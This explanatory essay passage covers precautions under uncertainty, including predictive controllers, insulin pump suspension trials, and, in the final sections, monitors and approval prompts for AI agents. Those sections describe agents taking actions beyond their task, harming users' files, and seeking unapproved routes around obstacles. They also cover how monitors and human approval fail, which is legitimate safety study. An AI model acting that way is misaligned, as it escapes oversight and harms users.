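Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) showed in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* that some predictive controllers work perfectly without disturbances but cannot tolerate even the smallest one. This can happen when plans must keep the plant within certain limits, or when every plan must end at a set point and the horizon is short.

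A made-up plant with two variables, *a* and *b*, illustrates the short horizon. The controller chooses an action *u* between 0 and 1, and then

next *a* = (1 − *u*)·*a*,  next *b* = *u*·√(*a*² + *b*²).

The target is *a* = *b* = 0, the horizon is two steps, and every plan must end exactly on target. If *a* is already 0, choosing *u* = 0 reaches the target at once. Otherwise, the only plan that qualifies is *u* = 1, which sets *a* to 0, followed by *u* = 0, which sets *b* to 0.

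Now let *b* start at 10, and let a disturbance push *a* to 0.001 before every decision. The controller chooses *u* = 1, which leaves *b* at 10. The disturbance resets *a* to 0.001 before the second step, so the controller makes a new plan that also begins with *u* = 1. It repeats the first half of its plan forever, and *b* never shrinks. A controller that finished its first plan would end up within a few thousandths of the target. A controller that replanned with a three-step horizon and a penalty on squared distance would too, because it could remove *b* first.

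In 2004 the same researchers proved that a predictive controller tolerates small disturbances if the total penalty of its best plan varies continuously with the state. The total doesn't vary continuously in the example, where moving *a* from 0 to 0.001 doubles it if the penalty is squared distance. Many ordinary designs do tolerate small disturbances, so these examples don't justify avoiding predictive control, but they are a reason to check a design.

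### Small actions that expire

An agent can also start with the part of a precaution that prevents the most loss per dollar. Suppose the warehouse manager can move the most valuable stock for $1,000, which would save $40,000 in a flood, and the rest for $9,000, which would save $60,000. By the cost-loss rule, moving the valuable stock is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 2.5%, and moving the rest is worthwhile only if it is above 15%. At 5%, the manager should move only the valuable stock. Splitting the work costs more if the manager later has to call the crew back.

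If an action can be undone, a designer can make it lapse unless a new forecast renews it. Suppose a controller turns up the heating for half an hour at a time, and only while the latest forecast includes a cold front. If the weather service goes offline just after a false alarm, the house gets half an hour of unnecessary heat instead of a whole night. But if the service goes offline before a real cold front, the extra heating also stops. Expiry is therefore a good choice when continuing the action needlessly would do more harm than stopping it too soon.

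### Shortening the horizon when models disagree

An agent with several models can limit its planning to the period over which the models roughly agree. Suppose a house is at 20 °C with the heating off, and it is 0 °C outdoors. One model gives the house a time constant of eight hours and another gives it ten. Their predictions differ by about half a degree after one hour and by 1 °C after about two hours and forty minutes. A controller that tolerated 1 °C of disagreement would plan no further ahead than that.

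The heating controller couldn't shorten the horizon much further, because a plan shorter than the floor's two-hour delay would end before the heating had any effect. A short horizon can also leave out a detour that a good plan needs, as it did for Alrasheed and colleagues' robot arm. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share the same mistakes.

Disagreement between models also doesn't show whether a small error will grow. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a monitor that estimates this growth and combines it with disagreement and recent errors to predict when a forecast will fail. They tested it on simulated networks of 8 to 64 connected parts. Where the parts were oscillators, the monitor identified failing forecasts better than a similar one without the growth estimates. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, it gained 0.13 on larger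 networks with familiar layouts and 0.09 on larger networks with new ones. It did slightly worse than the similar monitor where disturbances died out on their own.

The monitor therefore failed to meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was a gain in every setting. When they gave the rival monitor the same growth estimates, the first monitor's remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The monitor has no formal guarantee, and its ranking of risky forecasts doesn't show that its probabilities are right. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest using it to decide when to take a new observation. They did not test whether shortening the horizon would help.

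They also found that an agent shouldn't simply choose the action whose results it can predict best. With a simplified model of the oscillators, following that rule produced changes to the network that were worse on average than random ones. Choosing the change with the best predicted result worked much better, even though the predictions were imperfect.

### An insulin pump that stops early

Automated insulin delivery combines several of these designs. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Many therefore wear a pump that delivers it steadily, with larger doses at meals. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, or blood sugar. Too much insulin can make glucose fall low enough to cause a seizure, and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it.

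Early automatic pumps stopped the background flow of insulin only after glucose reached a low threshold. But insulin keeps working for hours, so glucose could continue to fall. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes the next step, predictive suspension, in which the pump forecasts glucose from its recent trend and the insulin still active in the body. Suppose glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 1 every minute. A pump that looks 30 minutes ahead and has a threshold of 80 would stop the flow now, because it predicts 70. This precaution is small and ends by itself. Depending on the system, the flow resumes after a fixed time, when glucose starts to rise or when the forecast improves.

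The PROLOG trial, reported in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018), tested predictive insulin suspension. In random order, 103 people aged 6 to 72 spent three weeks at home with predictive suspension and three weeks with a pump and sensor but no automatic suspension. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for an average of 3.1% of the time with suspension and 4.5% without it, a reduction of 31%. Average glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods, and time above 180 mg/dL did not increase with suspension. The only episode of severe low glucose occurred during a period without suspension.

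The pump stopped insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, while time with glucose below 70 fell by only about 20 minutes a day. The difference doesn't mean that most suspensions were false alarms, because a minute without insulin doesn't correspond to a minute of low glucose, and a successful suspension leaves no low to observe. The randomized comparison measures the benefit directly.

Other evidence suggests that suspending insulin can lead to high glucose the next morning. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes an earlier overnight trial of a different algorithm. Among people over 14, nights with a reading below 60 mg/dL fell from 33% to 21%, but nights followed by a morning reading above 180 mg/dL rose from 21% to 27%. That is about one extra high morning for every two nights of low glucose prevented. This seems a good trade, because a severe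 low at night is far more dangerous than one high morning.

### Counting insulin that has not worked yet

Like the controller of the water tank with the long channel, a pump that corrects high glucose can act again before its last correction has taken full effect. Suppose a person's glucose is 240, the target is 120 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The pump gives 3 units. Half an hour later glucose has fallen only to 230, so the same calculation produces a second dose of 2.75 units. Together the two doses could lower glucose by 230, to a potentially fatal level of 10.

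To prevent this, the pump subtracts the insulin on board, the insulin it has delivered that hasn't taken effect yet. A quarter of a unit has taken effect so far, which leaves 2.75 units on board, so the second dose is zero.

This subtraction also depends on a model. If insulin stays active longer than the model predicts, the pump subtracts too little and may give too much. If a blocked tube keeps insulin from reaching the body, the pump subtracts insulin that isn't there and holds back a dose the person needs. Some vending-machine models made a similar error when they counted on goods that hadn't arrived. A fixed cap on total insulin limits the first error but can make the second worse.

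People can also correct twice, by eating sugar when the pump has already stopped. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* examined 52 suspensions in ten people who took no extra carbohydrate. None involved low glucose, and the missing insulin was equivalent to about 7 grams of carbohydrate on average. Someone who also ate the 15 grams that doctors often recommend for low glucose might raise their glucose too far. But the analysis covered only suspensions in which nobody needed carbohydrate, so it can't show that stopping the pump is always enough.

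### Why some systems still ask about meals

Glucose from a meal usually rises faster than injected insulin can act. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 17 adults ate a meal without notifying their automated insulin system. Over the eight-hour session, their glucose was in the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL only 40% of the time with standard insulin and 49% with a faster kind. The difference between the insulins could be due to chance.

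Many systems therefore have users announce meals so that the pump can give insulin in advance. This is feedforward control, with the announcement as the early signal. Like the body's own early insulin, the advance dose is a problem if the meal doesn't come.

A system could instead predict meals itself. Garcia-Tirado, Colmegna and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Meal Anticipation for Improving Fully Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults*, tested this with 35 adults during three supervised days. In the five hours after breakfast, participants' glucose was in the target range 75% of the time when they announced meals, 58% with full automation and 63% when the automated system also anticipated meals. The last two figures don't differ significantly. The researchers also served dinner an hour and a half late, and anticipation did not increase episodes of low glucose. If the early doses were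 small, that could explain both the lack of a significant improvement after breakfast and the lack of added risk when dinner was late.

Full automation did better in a longer trial. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had 73 adults use an open-source system and announce their meals for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned about half to stop announcing meals for another 12. At the end, glucose was in range 66% of the time for those who had stopped and 69% for the others. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse without announcements to 1.7 points better. The system may therefore work equally well without announcements, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss of about an hour and a half in range each day. *Fully closed-loop systems*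 describes a study of 16 adolescents with similar results in every mode, but the study was too small to detect differences.

Researchers are also testing fully automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial with 26 adults on dialysis, whose blood sugar was in the target range 53% of the time with automated delivery and 38% with their usual insulin treatment. They also had slightly fewer episodes of low blood sugar. MedTech Dive reports that the pump maker Insulet has tested its own system in 24 people and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027. Both studies compared full automation with conventional treatment, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from prediction.

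### Asking the user before a critical action

A software agent often can't test an action on a small scale first, because an action such as a purchase either goes through or doesn't. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) proposes a detector called InferAct, which runs only when an agent attempts an action listed as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". A language model infers the agent's task from what it has done so far, then checks whether completing that task would satisfy the user's request. If a user asked for blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent is about to buy custom-sized ones, InferAct alerts the user.

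On a shopping benchmark, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 48% after three rounds of feedback, compared with 57% when every task was checked. But Fang and colleagues mostly simulated the user with GPT-4 Turbo, which had access to the right answers. Judging from the published scores, when GPT-4 Turbo was the detector, about 71% of its alarms were correct in shopping but 44% in household chores. It raised one false alarm because it considered whether an apple should be sliced before heating.

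InferAct has no statistical guarantee. It depends on designers listing every critical action, the request being clear and the user answering correctly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add a check that doesn't need the user. If an agent can't confirm the current state, it tries one limited check, then either continues or hands the task to a person. In their preliminary test of 144 scenarios, enforcing pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability on authorized tasks was 75% to 92%.

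### Limiting false interventions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use statistics to limit how often a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. A program learns warning signs from past runs, such as repeated actions that fail. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1, much like the running total in Wald's test. Each step with a warning multiplies the score by

e^λ / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^λ),

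and each step without one multiplies it by 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^λ). Here *p* is a reference rate of warnings and λ sets how much each step counts. The monitor stops the run if the score reaches 1/α.

In their test, *p* was 0.78, λ was about 0.33 and α was 0.01. A warning raised the score by about 6.5% and a quiet step lowered it by about 23%, so one quiet step cancelled about four warnings. With no quiet steps, the score needed 73 warnings to reach 100. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If warnings in a good run are no more likely than *p*, the game is at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

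The full limit on false stops is higher than α because some good runs have more warnings than the reference rate and the program learns from a limited sample. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that leaving one run out of the training data would barely change the monitor's behaviour. Upgrading the agent could break the first assumption. The test had only 34 successful training runs, for which the paper's simplified formula gives an extra allowance for false stops of about 34% (with 90% confidence), even if the learned rules are perfectly stable and comparable runs are unlimited.

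On 120 new coding tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. The false-stop rate was 14%, but with so few successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor reduced the text the model processed by 34%. Of the runs it let continue, 22% succeeded, compared with 18% of all runs without it, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. The monitor is worthwhile if the computing saved is worth more than the three solutions lost.

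### Do people check what they approve?

A request for approval protects the user only if the user checks it. Frequent requests may lead people to approve without looking, which researchers call approval fatigue. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

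The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so asking less often would not solve most of the problem. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

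An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to just under 90%. Anthropic published this comparison to support making the classifier the default. The comparison doesn't include how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, so nobody can calculate whether it would pass the kind of cost test that the robot monitors failed.

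Fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules about what an agent could do without asking received fewer requests to approve actions that went beyond the task, but they approved a larger share of those requests. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

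Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

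People may also check more carefully when they review a whole plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference is probably because a plan has more to disagree with, while most single commands are safe. An approved plan is still only a forecast of what the agent will do. If the agent meets an obstacle, it may look for a route the user never considered, so it needs a separate check before any action that can't be undone.
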